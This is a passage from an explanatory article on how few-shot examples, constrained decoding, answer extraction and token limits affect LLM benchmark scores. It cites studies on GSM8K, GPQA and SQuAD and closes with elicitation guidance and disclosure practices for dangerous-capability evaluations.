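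Besides fixing the answer's position, the constraint set a minimum and maximum length for the reasoning. Hugging Face notes that changing these limits can change the score, so some of the benefit may have come from controlling the reasoning's length, which examples also influence.

The models were small and are now old, and Dottxt has a commercial interest in the result. The GSM8K effect is still too large to dismiss, at least for models like Pearl-7B-slerp. The results on GPQA are much weaker. Hugging Face ran 190 questions from GPQA Diamond with one to five examples in five different orders:

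| GPQA, average over all prompts | Accuracy, not enforced | Accuracy, enforced | Standard deviation, not enforced | Standard deviation, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 23.6% | 29.4% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 23.9% | 30.5% | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |

Mistral's scores varied almost as much with enforcement as without it. Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 190 questions, the margin of error is up to 6.6 points, and testing more prompts does little to reduce it if a model tends to repeat its answers across prompts, so the enforced scores are not clearly better than guessing.

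### Points from guessing

Enforcement can raise multiple-choice scores even if the model knows nothing. Suppose that the program can't read a share u of the answers and each question has k options. If the software forces a choice and the model picks at random, the score rises by

**u / k**

If 20% of the answers are unreadable and each question has four options, replacing those answers with random guesses adds 0.20 / 4 = 0.05, or five points, to accuracy. It would add ten points with two options and two points with ten options. On GSM8K, it would add almost nothing, because a random number is rarely correct.

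On GPQA, constrained decoding raised Mistral's score by 5.8 points and Zephyr's by 6.6. Guessing alone could explain these gains if about a quarter of the unconstrained answers were unreadable, but neither article reports how many were.

Guessing can also make examples look more replaceable than they are. Suppose that, on four-option questions, 20% of zero-shot answers and 4% of few-shot answers are unreadable. If constrained decoding replaces these with random guesses, it adds about five points to the zero-shot score and one point to the few-shot score. The gain from examples shrinks by four points, even though the added points all come from guessing. To remove this effect, an evaluator can give each unreadable answer in the unconstrained runs 1/k of a point, where k is the number of options.

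A forced choice isn't always a guess. If the model has already worked out the answer and only failed to state its letter, constrained decoding gives it credit it deserves. Comparing the gain in score with u/k gives a rough idea of how much of the gain could be luck.

### Prompts that don't describe the enforced format

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, report results that seem to contradict the case for replacing examples with constrained decoding. They tested eleven open models with four to eight billion parameters, five base and six instruction-tuned. Most of the relevant tests used SQuAD, in which a model answers a question from a passage. The software restricted the output to a JSON object with a single "answer" field.

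Averaged over all the models, adding examples raised scores more with constrained decoding than without it. If constrained decoding made examples redundant, adding them should have raised scores less.

The scoring explains part of this. It counted any response containing the right answer as correct, so a free-text answer could not lose points for being wordy or putting the answer in the wrong place. Examples therefore could not raise free-text scores much by making answers easier to extract. With enforcement, they could still help the model work within an unfamiliar format. The test is good evidence that models can need help with an enforced format, but it provides little evidence of how much of an ordinary few-shot gain enforcement would remove.

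Schall and de Melo also enforced JSON while using a prompt written for free text:

| SQuAD, answer contained in output, in % | Free text | JSON enforced, prompt adapted to JSON | JSON enforced, free-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 64.7 | 71.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.5 | 59.6 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek, base | 75.9 | 53.3 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 75.4 | 58.1 | 12.1 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 72.0 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
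| **Average, five base models** | **66.1** | **56.1** | **14.8** |
| **Average, six instruction-tuned models** | **70.7** | **62.4** | **56.8** |

Mistral 7B's base version fell from 71.5% to 4.6% when the prompt didn't describe the enforced format. The SQuAD prompts normally had nine examples, so the free-text version probably contained nine plain answers, and the software then made the model begin its own with a brace. This broke the pattern at the first token, which matters most for a base model. Examples and enforcement can therefore conflict badly, and the loss might be smaller with no examples.

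The free-text prompt lowered scores much less for instruction-tuned models. OLMo's instruction-tuned version fell from 50.6% with the adapted prompt to 17.4% with the free-text one, but the other five averaged 64.7% and 64.6%, respectively. Schall and de Melo conclude that models need both an adapted prompt and enough examples to learn an enforced format, but their results don't show that most of the instruction-tuned models needed the adapted prompt.

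The paper's other main finding is that enforcement often helps base models and often hurts instruction-tuned ones. The SQuAD results support only the claim about instruction-tuned models. All six of those models scored between 2 and 11 points lower with enforcement than with free text. Two base models gained, but the other three lost between 17 and 34 points. Averaged over all five, the base models lost slightly more than the instruction-tuned models.

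A base model can still gain a lot when the format specifies what to write. In one test without examples, models had to write a biography that gave the person's birth year, birthplace and occupation. Llama 3 8B's base version got none of these details right in free text, but got 35.3% right when the schema had a separate field for each. The software writes the field names into the output, where the model can read them, so they work a little like instructions. But the other four base models changed by less than six points in either direction.

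### From zero to four examples

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most useful comparison in *Thinking Before Constraining*, because they report all four scores for seven instruction-tuned models. One of their tasks was Last Letter. In free text, the program looked for the answer after a phrase such as "answer is". The constrained version used the stricter form of In-Writing, which enforces a short JSON answer only after free reasoning:

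| Last Letter, accuracy in % | Free text, no examples | Free text, 4 examples | Constrained answer, no examples | Constrained answer, 4 examples | Share of gain that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.6 | 55.0 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 118% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.8 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.4 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 109% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 21.7 | 45.1 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 110% |
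| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.6 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 88.1 | Gain too small |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.9 | 87.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 | Gain too small |
| **Average** | **48.7** | **68.1** | **74.8** | **76.5** | **92%** |

Four examples raised the average free-text score by 19.4 points but the average constrained score by only 1.6. Six of the seven models scored higher with constrained decoding and no examples than with free text and four examples. On this task, constrained decoding could usually replace the examples.

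Qwen3-4B is the exception. Its gain fell from 43.4 points to 18.7, but it remained large even though the software made every answer readable. The gain was almost the same, at 18.9 points, when a second model read the answers from the same responses, so the examples evidently improved the answers themselves. Without examples, Qwen3-4B wrote only about 100 tokens per response, fewer than the other Qwen models, so the examples may have helped by leading it to spell out the letters more carefully.

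The exact shares are uncertain because the zero-shot scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues averaged scores over nine versions of each prompt. Qwen3-4B's free-text scores had a standard deviation of 26.2 points without examples and 2.9 with four. If the versions are treated as independent, the margin of error on its free-text gain is about 18 points. Even if the constrained gain were exact, the share that disappears could be anywhere from about 28% to 69%.

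Enforcement also made the scores vary less. Without examples, it reduced the standard deviation from 26.2 to 7.1 points for Qwen3-4B and from 21.9 to 4.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. This is better evidence than the GPQA experiment that enforcement can make scores less sensitive to the prompt, though much of the original variation came from whether the model wrote the expected closing phrase.

The prompts and examples were not ideal for either kind of output. The prompts specified a closing phrase but never mentioned JSON, so the format shown in the examples helped only the free-text score. Examples ending in JSON might have helped the constrained answers more. The constraint also prevented spaces between letters, so it helped with more than marking where the answer begins.

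On GSM8K, four examples raised the average free-text score by 11.4 points but lowered the average constrained score by 2.1 points. All seven models did slightly worse with examples when the software enforced the answer format.

Failures to extract answers explain most of the GSM8K result. Without examples, the program could read only 47% of Qwen3-1.7B's free-text answers and 71% of Qwen3-4B's. Dividing each model's score by its share of readable answers gives about 74% and 88%, close to the constrained scores of 76.2% and 88.8%. The models could already solve the problems, and either examples or constrained decoding could make their answers readable.

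Nguyen and colleagues likewise attribute the free-text gains to models using the expected phrase more often. This explains why examples helped free text, but not why they lowered most of the constrained scores or why Qwen3-4B still had a large remaining gain on Last Letter.

The 2024 finding that one example is enough doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3.5-2B's constrained score on GSM8K was 71.4% without examples, 55.5% with one and 65.8% with four. On Last Letter, one example lowered its average from 72.4% to 47.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points.

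Examples could also lower scores when the constraint covered the reasoning. On Last Letter, four examples lowered the average score for five of six models that reasoned inside JSON, although the standard deviations reached 34 points. This count excludes a seventh model, Qwen3.5-2B, because its constrained scores and standard deviations are identical for Last Letter and GSM8K, which looks like a copying error.

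A good reader can replace the format part of the examples too. In *Constrained Decoding*, their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues report Last Letter scores for six of the same models when Qwen3-32B extracts the final answer:

| Last Letter, average of six Qwen models | Gain from four examples |
|---|---|
| Pattern reads the free-text answer | 18.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B reads it | 3.0 points |
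| Qwen3-32B reads it, with its own output constrained | 2.4 points |

Most of the gain from examples disappeared with better extraction, before Nguyen and colleagues added any constraint. Constrained decoding replaced the examples here mainly because it solved the same extraction problem slightly more completely. The researchers concluded that examples had little effect on reasoning and ran the rest of their experiments zero-shot.

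Reddy and colleagues' GSM8K results suggest the same thing. For four of their six models, enforcing JSON without examples and showing three examples without enforcement gave scores within 1.4 points of each other. They didn't report a score for three examples with enforcement, so it isn't clear whether the two gains would add up.

### Where examples still help

GSM8K and Last Letter questions are self-contained, but in political text classification, the category boundaries depend on the project. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences from party platforms, reports of US protests and reports of political violence in Pakistan. For each text, the researchers retrieved the most similar labelled examples from the training data:

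| Llama 3.3 70B, weighted F1 | Category names only | Names and definitions | Similar examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms (49 categories) | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.610 |
| US protests (8 categories) | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.685 |
| Political violence (12 categories) | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.805 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, giving more weight to common ones. The prompt with examples scored at least ten points higher than the better of the two other prompts on party platforms and political violence, but only about two points higher on protests.

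Format explains little of these gains. Random examples show the format just as well as similar ones, yet they lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. The useful information was which labels went with which texts. A simple program that gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks with large gains.

Mishra and colleagues also checked whether constrained decoding changed their conclusions. Across 48 comparisons between prompts, no significant difference reversed direction, though six gained or lost significance. This November 2026 result is some of the most direct evidence that examples can still help when software limits the output to allowed labels.

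On tasks with complex outputs, examples may also be a poor substitute for enforcement. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, asked models to turn a document into a tree showing how its clauses relate to each other. Each clause had to appear in order, and the model had to combine the clauses with a valid sequence of operations. They gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, five solved examples and the correct clause boundaries, and ran it with and without an enforced grammar:

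| Qwen3.5-397B, five examples | Invalid outputs without a grammar | Score without a grammar | Score with a grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT (*Wall Street Journal* articles) | 13 of 38 | 12.4 | 28.1 |
| GUM (16 kinds of text) | 30 of 32 | 1.4 | 20.1 |

The score is an F-score for trees with the correct structure and relations. Without a grammar, five examples were clearly not enough to get valid outputs reliably, especially on GUM. But that run also had a smaller context limit (65,536 tokens instead of 262,144), so some failures may have come from reaching that limit. Adding the grammar to the examples improved the score a lot, but the experiment has no zero-shot score, so it can't show how much the examples helped once the grammar was in use.

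In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), LLaMA-7B, given four examples but no grammar, had an F1 of only 11.9 on an information extraction task. The grammar-constrained models did significantly better across the paper's tasks.

Even with the grammar, Qwen3.5-397B was far from solving the task. A parser with about 400 million parameters that was trained on the task scored 55.5 on RST-DT and 51.3 on GUM.

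Newer commercial models may also gain little accuracy from enforcement if the prompt already gives the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 on 115 audio items with and without enforcement, keeping the schema in the prompt both times. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of responses that passed the JSON check rose by almost ten points for the two Gemini models but fell by six for GPT-5.4. With enforcement, at most 27% of the values were correct, so nearly all remaining errors were in the content.

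### What a grammar cannot convey

A required format can rule out some wrong answers, but it usually leaves part of the task unexplained:

| What the model needs to know | What the format can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put the answer | A fixed phrase or field | Nothing about position |
| How to write a quantity | A number without a currency sign | Which unit to use |
| How to round | The number of decimal places | Whether to round or cut off the remaining digits |
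| Which labels to use | A fixed list | What each label means |
| How many items to return | A minimum and maximum | Which items the task requires |

An answer can satisfy the format constraint and still be wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a benchmark question is the average of 3, 4 and 4, rounded to the nearest whole number, but the prompt doesn't mention rounding. The model calculates 3.67 and begins its answer with "3". Because the software allows only whole numbers, it blocks the decimal point, and the model stops at 3 instead of giving the correct answer, 4. Adding an instruction to round to the nearest whole number could fix this without examples.

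*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, with and without schema enforcement. One task was to extract prices from a receipt as numbers. Without enforcement, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote the prices as text, sometimes with a dollar sign, and scored zero. Enforcing the schema raised both scores to 100%, because the models had already found the right prices and only the data type was wrong.

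Another task required a model to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without enforcement. The schema allowed a single call, so the incomplete response was valid. A stricter schema could have required two calls, but then the evaluator would have been building part of the solution into the format. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls with one of the engines and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

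Each of these results comes from one hand-written task, so they can't show how common such failures are. They illustrate a distinction Verma also makes, between enforcing the shape of an output and getting the model to do what the user intended.

A carefully designed format can help more by making the model write useful text. Gessler and Zeldes first used a grammar that allowed only tree-building operations, then made the model copy each clause before placing it. In a preliminary test with the smaller Qwen3.5-122B on 29 documents, copying the clauses raised the score from 14.7 to 28.1. The grammar didn't explain any of the relations, but repeating the clauses probably helped the model keep track of which ones it was combining.

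The meanings of labels are harder to build into a format. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a 2026 study of medical records, found that a model with zero-shot prompts made mistakes about what counted as surgery, a compressive wrap or a pneumatic pump. Correcting these mistakes required adding examples or rewording the prompts. A list of allowed answers would not have specified what each category included.

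Written definitions may not be enough either. Mishra and colleagues gave each category's definition to a different label and checked whether models followed the new definitions. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B's answers matched the labels' original meanings 55.8% of the time and the new definitions only 10.8%. When they also relabelled the examples to match, models followed the new definitions much more often. A grammar that allowed only these labels would have accepted either answer.

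## How evaluators choose examples and answer formats today

Examples can convey things that a grammar can't, but in *Lecture 12* (2026), which accompanies the textbook, Lambert considers them very rare now for models that follow instructions, except on tasks that the models' training did not cover. Lambert recalls that the tests for Tülu 3 still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in the summer of 2024, and that zero-shot was standard by early 2025.

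### Why base models still get examples

Evaluators still test base models with the old few-shot prompts, typically with five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, because these models need a pattern to continue. Log-likelihood scoring also remains common for base models. It avoids having to extract an answer from generated text, and it involves no random sampling, so testing the same model twice gives practically the same score. This low noise helps developers compare training runs that may differ only slightly. Lambert's textbook describes reducing such noise as a main purpose of a laboratory's internal tests.

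OpenAI argues against including examples in prompts for instruction-tuned models in *simple-evals*, the code it released to document the scores it published with its models. It describes few-shot and role-playing prompts as carryovers from base models and from models that were worse at following instructions. Its own prompts are mostly zero-shot, with a chain of thought and a plain instruction, because OpenAI believes this better reflects realistic use. For reasoning models, evaluators also worry that examples sometimes lower scores.

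However, evaluators often keep the old settings for older benchmarks. Inspect Evals still puts ten examples in its GSM8K prompt by default, and a sample configuration in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* uses eight.

OpenAI kept three examples for DROP, a reading test that scores answers by the words they share with the answer key. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 82.2 on DROP, while the full GPT-4.1 scored 79.4. The full model scored at least seven points higher than nano on each of the other six tests in the table. It may have worded its DROP answers less like the key. If so, three examples were not enough to remove the effect of style.

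### Settings in current testing programs

EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness* leaves many of these choices to its users, who can switch a task between prompt formats, such as lettered options and generated text, when starting a test. Its page on Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K lists a plain version, a chain-of-thought version, a version that samples several solutions per question, and one that follows Meta's prompt format. To reproduce Meta's published score, the user also has to present the examples as earlier turns of a conversation and apply the model's chat formatting. Naming only the benchmark and the harness therefore does not fully describe a test.

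Scores can also depend on the version of the evaluation program. EleutherAI's *Releases* records an update to the prompts and answer extraction for GSM8K, MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Before the update, Orca 2, a small Microsoft model, scored 0% on BBH with a zero-shot chain of thought. Many BBH questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing alone should score above zero, and the 0% most likely came from a failure to extract the model's answers.

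The number of examples has varied just as much. In *The lm-evaluation-harness results are different from the leaderboard results*, a user of Hugging Face's leaderboard lists commands with 25 examples for ARC, ten for HellaSwag and five for MMLU. Somani (2024) found that organisations comparing their models had reported different numbers of examples for the same benchmark, and recommended testing large models with zero to two examples.

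Two organisations that test many companies' models use zero-shot prompts. Epoch AI, a research group, uses them with a chain of thought for GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists zero-shot instructions as one of the four principles in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | Examples | How the program marks the answer |
|---|---|---|
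| Inspect Evals, GSM8K | 10 by default | Compares the result after "ANSWER:" with the key |
| OpenAI, GPQA | None | Uses a regular expression |
| OpenAI, DROP | 3 | Measures shared words |
| Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond | None | Requires "Answer:" and a letter |
| Artificial Analysis, multiple choice | None | Uses a regular expression |
| Artificial Analysis, HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | None | Has a model check whether the answer matches the key |

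Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI lists constrained decoding among its settings, and Artificial Analysis does not include it in its general test parameters. All three request a format and then try to read whatever the model writes. One likely reason is that companies' interfaces differ in which formats they can enforce, while a request works with any model.

Extraction rules also contain choices that readers are unlikely to guess. XTuner's code for GSM8K searches only the last 300 characters of a long response, on the assumption that the answer comes at the end. A model that gives its answer first and then explains it at length would get no credit.

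Token limits differ even more. NVIDIA's sample configuration for GSM8K stops the model after 256 tokens, a limit that sharply lowered Qwen3-8B's score in Verma's tests. Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models 16,384 tokens and allows reasoning models as many as their developers permit.

Most of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current main index ask a model to write code, produce files or operate other software, and none is multiple choice. Format still matters in these tests. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates several weeks of office work, a model has to save each file under an exact name and submit it by calling a "finish" tool. Work that it doesn't submit this way gets no marks.

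Tool calls can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Lambert cites a case in which three bugs in the software running Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept the share of successful tool calls below 20%. After developers fixed the bugs, the same model reached 99.9%.

### Two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Laboratories rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce their scores. Lambert mentions rumours that major laboratories use custom prompts for important benchmarks, and notes that they do not disclose all the formats behind their figures. OpenAI's *simple-evals* was an exception, but OpenAI stopped adding results for new models in July 2025. Its table lists the prompt as "unknown" for all ten models from other companies.

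Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but could not determine which ones, because developers often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. Most of Epoch AI's standard error comes from the limited number of questions, but both scores should be based on the same 198, which leaves variation between runs. Lambert reports that when the Olmo 3 developers measured this variation for 14 models, the standard deviation on GPQA was about 1.5 points. The gap is more than six times as large.

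Extraction failures could explain the gap if Epoch AI's program missed about 15% of the answers (1 − 55/65), assuming it was equally likely to miss correct and incorrect ones. That would be a high rate for such a capable model, so the prompt or the sampling settings may have mattered more. Epoch AI publishes its code and the full outputs, so readers could count the missed answers. But without the same information from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can settle the cause. Hugging Face could find the cause in the earlier case of LLaMA's MMLU scores because it had the code for all three versions of the test.

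### Low scores as evidence of safety

Some tests measure whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. If a developer uses a low score to argue that a model lacks such an ability, and the score understates what the model can do, the developer could release it with too few safeguards.

Suppose the hypothetical model from the first section took a test of this kind with 1,000 questions, and its developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 70% or more. The zero-shot score was 65%, with a margin of error of about three points, so the developer could say with 95% confidence that the model was below the threshold. But 80% of its outputs contained the correct answer. The margin accounts only for the sampling of questions, so a larger test would shrink the margin and make the developer more confident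 in the wrong conclusion.

Real scores can be misleading in the same way. Epoch AI reports that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't follow the required format. If their readable answers were at least as good as guesses, the program could read no more than 60% of the answers from a model that scored 15% (0.15 / 0.25). On a test of dangerous knowledge, such a score would look reassuring but be very weak evidence of what the model knew.

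The gap can be much larger when a model works as an agent. Lambert reports that in one environment of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a hand-made harness. A harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools and manages its context. A harness made for a particular environment may contain part of the solution, so the 97.1% may not measure the model's ability alone.

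*The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after their release. A developer therefore can't prove that its elicitation was sufficient just by reporting that it tried. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that their elicitation was sufficient. They think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well.

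### What elicitation guidance asks for

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the most specific guidance on format failures (METR, 2024). Its guidelines are for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, such as better prompts, tools or additional training. Evaluators first improve the model's performance on development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy and general fix, "real" failures have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" are failures where a fix for one task might cause problems on another.

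| What went wrong | How METR classifies it |
|---|---|
| The model didn't follow a simple format | Spurious |
| The scoring program marked the answer incorrectly | Spurious |
| The instructions were ambiguous, and the model made a reasonable choice that earned little credit | Spurious |
| An incorrect token limit stopped the run early | Spurious |
| The model checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens | Tradeoff |
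| The model lacked a fact or hint needed for one particular task | Real |
| The model reasoned incorrectly about a difficult concept | Real |

These categories cover most of the ways a zero-shot score can fall below a model's ability. Evaluators must fix every spurious failure in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, correct the individual mistake and continue, or count the run as a success. Under these rules, an evaluator could not leave the hypothetical model's score at 65%.

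The rules also suggest treating examples differently depending on what they show. Examples that show only the format would fix a spurious failure. Examples that show where a dataset draws the line between two categories supply information specific to one task. METR would probably treat the lack of that information as a real limitation, which evaluators should try to overcome on the development tasks but should not correct in the final test.

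METR also asks evaluators to explain each failed run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) sets the standard by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the results. This standard is useful because someone can check it later by having another team try. METR described the elicitation guidelines as informed guesses, and it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

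The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a similar checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that could raise performance, including chain of thought. Researchers also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

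AISI's summary of the checklist doesn't mention few-shot prompts, but an earlier account of its question-and-answer tests does. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe dividing the questions into three sets. Researchers took examples for the prompt from the first set, chose the best techniques on the second, and used the third only for the final test. Without this separation, they could reach 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt.

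They found it important to choose the techniques separately for each model, since some models responded particularly well to examples. This conflicts with Artificial Analysis' policy of testing every model under identical conditions. Identical prompts suit a ranking, but they may understate the ability of a model that would do better with a different prompt.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's tests asked for open-ended answers of 100 to 400 words, so pattern matching could not extract them. Another model graded each answer, and giving this grader examples significantly improved it. Examples can therefore influence a score even when the tested model sees none. The researchers also found it informative to report accuracy both on all questions and on only those the model attempted, which helps separate refusals from wrong answers.

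The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation (methods for drawing out a model's capabilities) to minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The code lists prompt engineering, more computing time, tools and fine-tuning as methods, but its elicitation rules don't mention examples or answer formats.

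The code also requires that evaluation teams have the resources to inspect results for software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. Where appropriate, they must have access to raw model outputs such as logits, the numbers a model uses to calculate token probabilities. This could allow log-likelihood scoring of models whose public interfaces hide those numbers. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

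Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Public reporting was still uneven in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the code's elicitation standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and better prompts, though OpenAI's GPT-5 report did not specify which tests used some of these methods. The paper's table lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they reported, but readers could not tell. The table does not cover few-shot examples or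 extraction rates for any developer.

### Typical use or best performance

The main argument for zero-shot testing is that most people ask questions without including solved examples, so a zero-shot score is a better guide to the answers they will get. Zero-shot testing also takes less effort than a thorough search for the best prompt, and it gives evaluators less room to favour one model by working harder on its prompt.

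Removing the examples doesn't make a test representative of typical use, though. Lunardi and colleagues also gave their models five reworded versions of each question. Scores fell significantly, although the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. A zero-shot score on the original wording may therefore overstate how well a model answers the same question in a user's own words.

METR points out that if many people can use a model, some will try many different approaches, and anyone who obtains the model itself can train it further. The argument for measuring best performance is that, in that case, a safety decision has to consider the most successful attempts, even if the average user would never come close to them.

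The best-case approach can overstate risk. Ideally, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would repeat the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the techniques that such users would realistically have. In practice, they did it once with as many useful techniques as possible, which they call a compromise. Choosing the best of several prompts can also inflate a score through luck. With 200 questions and five prompts that each have a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score would average about 64% if the results were independent. Choosing the prompt on separate questions, as AISI did, avoids this inflation.

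The choice depends on the decision the score will inform. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how it performs with the company's own prompts, while a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards needs to know what a skilled and persistent person could get from it. The EU code requires signatories to match both the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions of its expected use.

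Neither purpose justifies marking "That's Cassiopeia" wrong on an astronomy question, since both an ordinary user and someone trying to misuse the model would understand the answer. Strict extraction makes sense when another program has to use the output, because a badly formatted answer would fail there too. In other cases, fixing extraction improves both kinds of measurement, while adding examples makes the test less like ordinary use unless users would supply them too.

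A reader needs different information to interpret each kind of score:

| What to disclose | If the score represents typical use | If the score represents best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text and why it resembles real requests | Every approach tried and how evaluators chose the final one |
| Examples | How many, and whether users would provide them | How many, where they came from and how evaluators kept them separate from the test |
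| Answer format | Any request or constraint, the extraction rule and the share of unreadable answers | The same, plus how evaluators dealt with unreadable answers |
| Limits | Tokens, tools and attempts per question | The same, plus whether higher limits still raised the score |
| Remaining failures | How often the model refused or ran out of tokens | Why the model failed and whether an easy fix remains |

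Evaluators can commit to many of these choices before they see any results, which makes it harder to pick the most favorable score afterwards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for such pre-registration and for reporting.

Developers can't always publish their full prompts, because a prompt from a test of dangerous knowledge might itself be harmful. The EU code allows companies to leave sensitive material out of their public summaries while giving the Commission's AI Office more detail on request. But even when the questions have to stay secret, a developer could publish the number of examples, the token limit and the share of unreadable answers, since disclosing these isn't dangerous.
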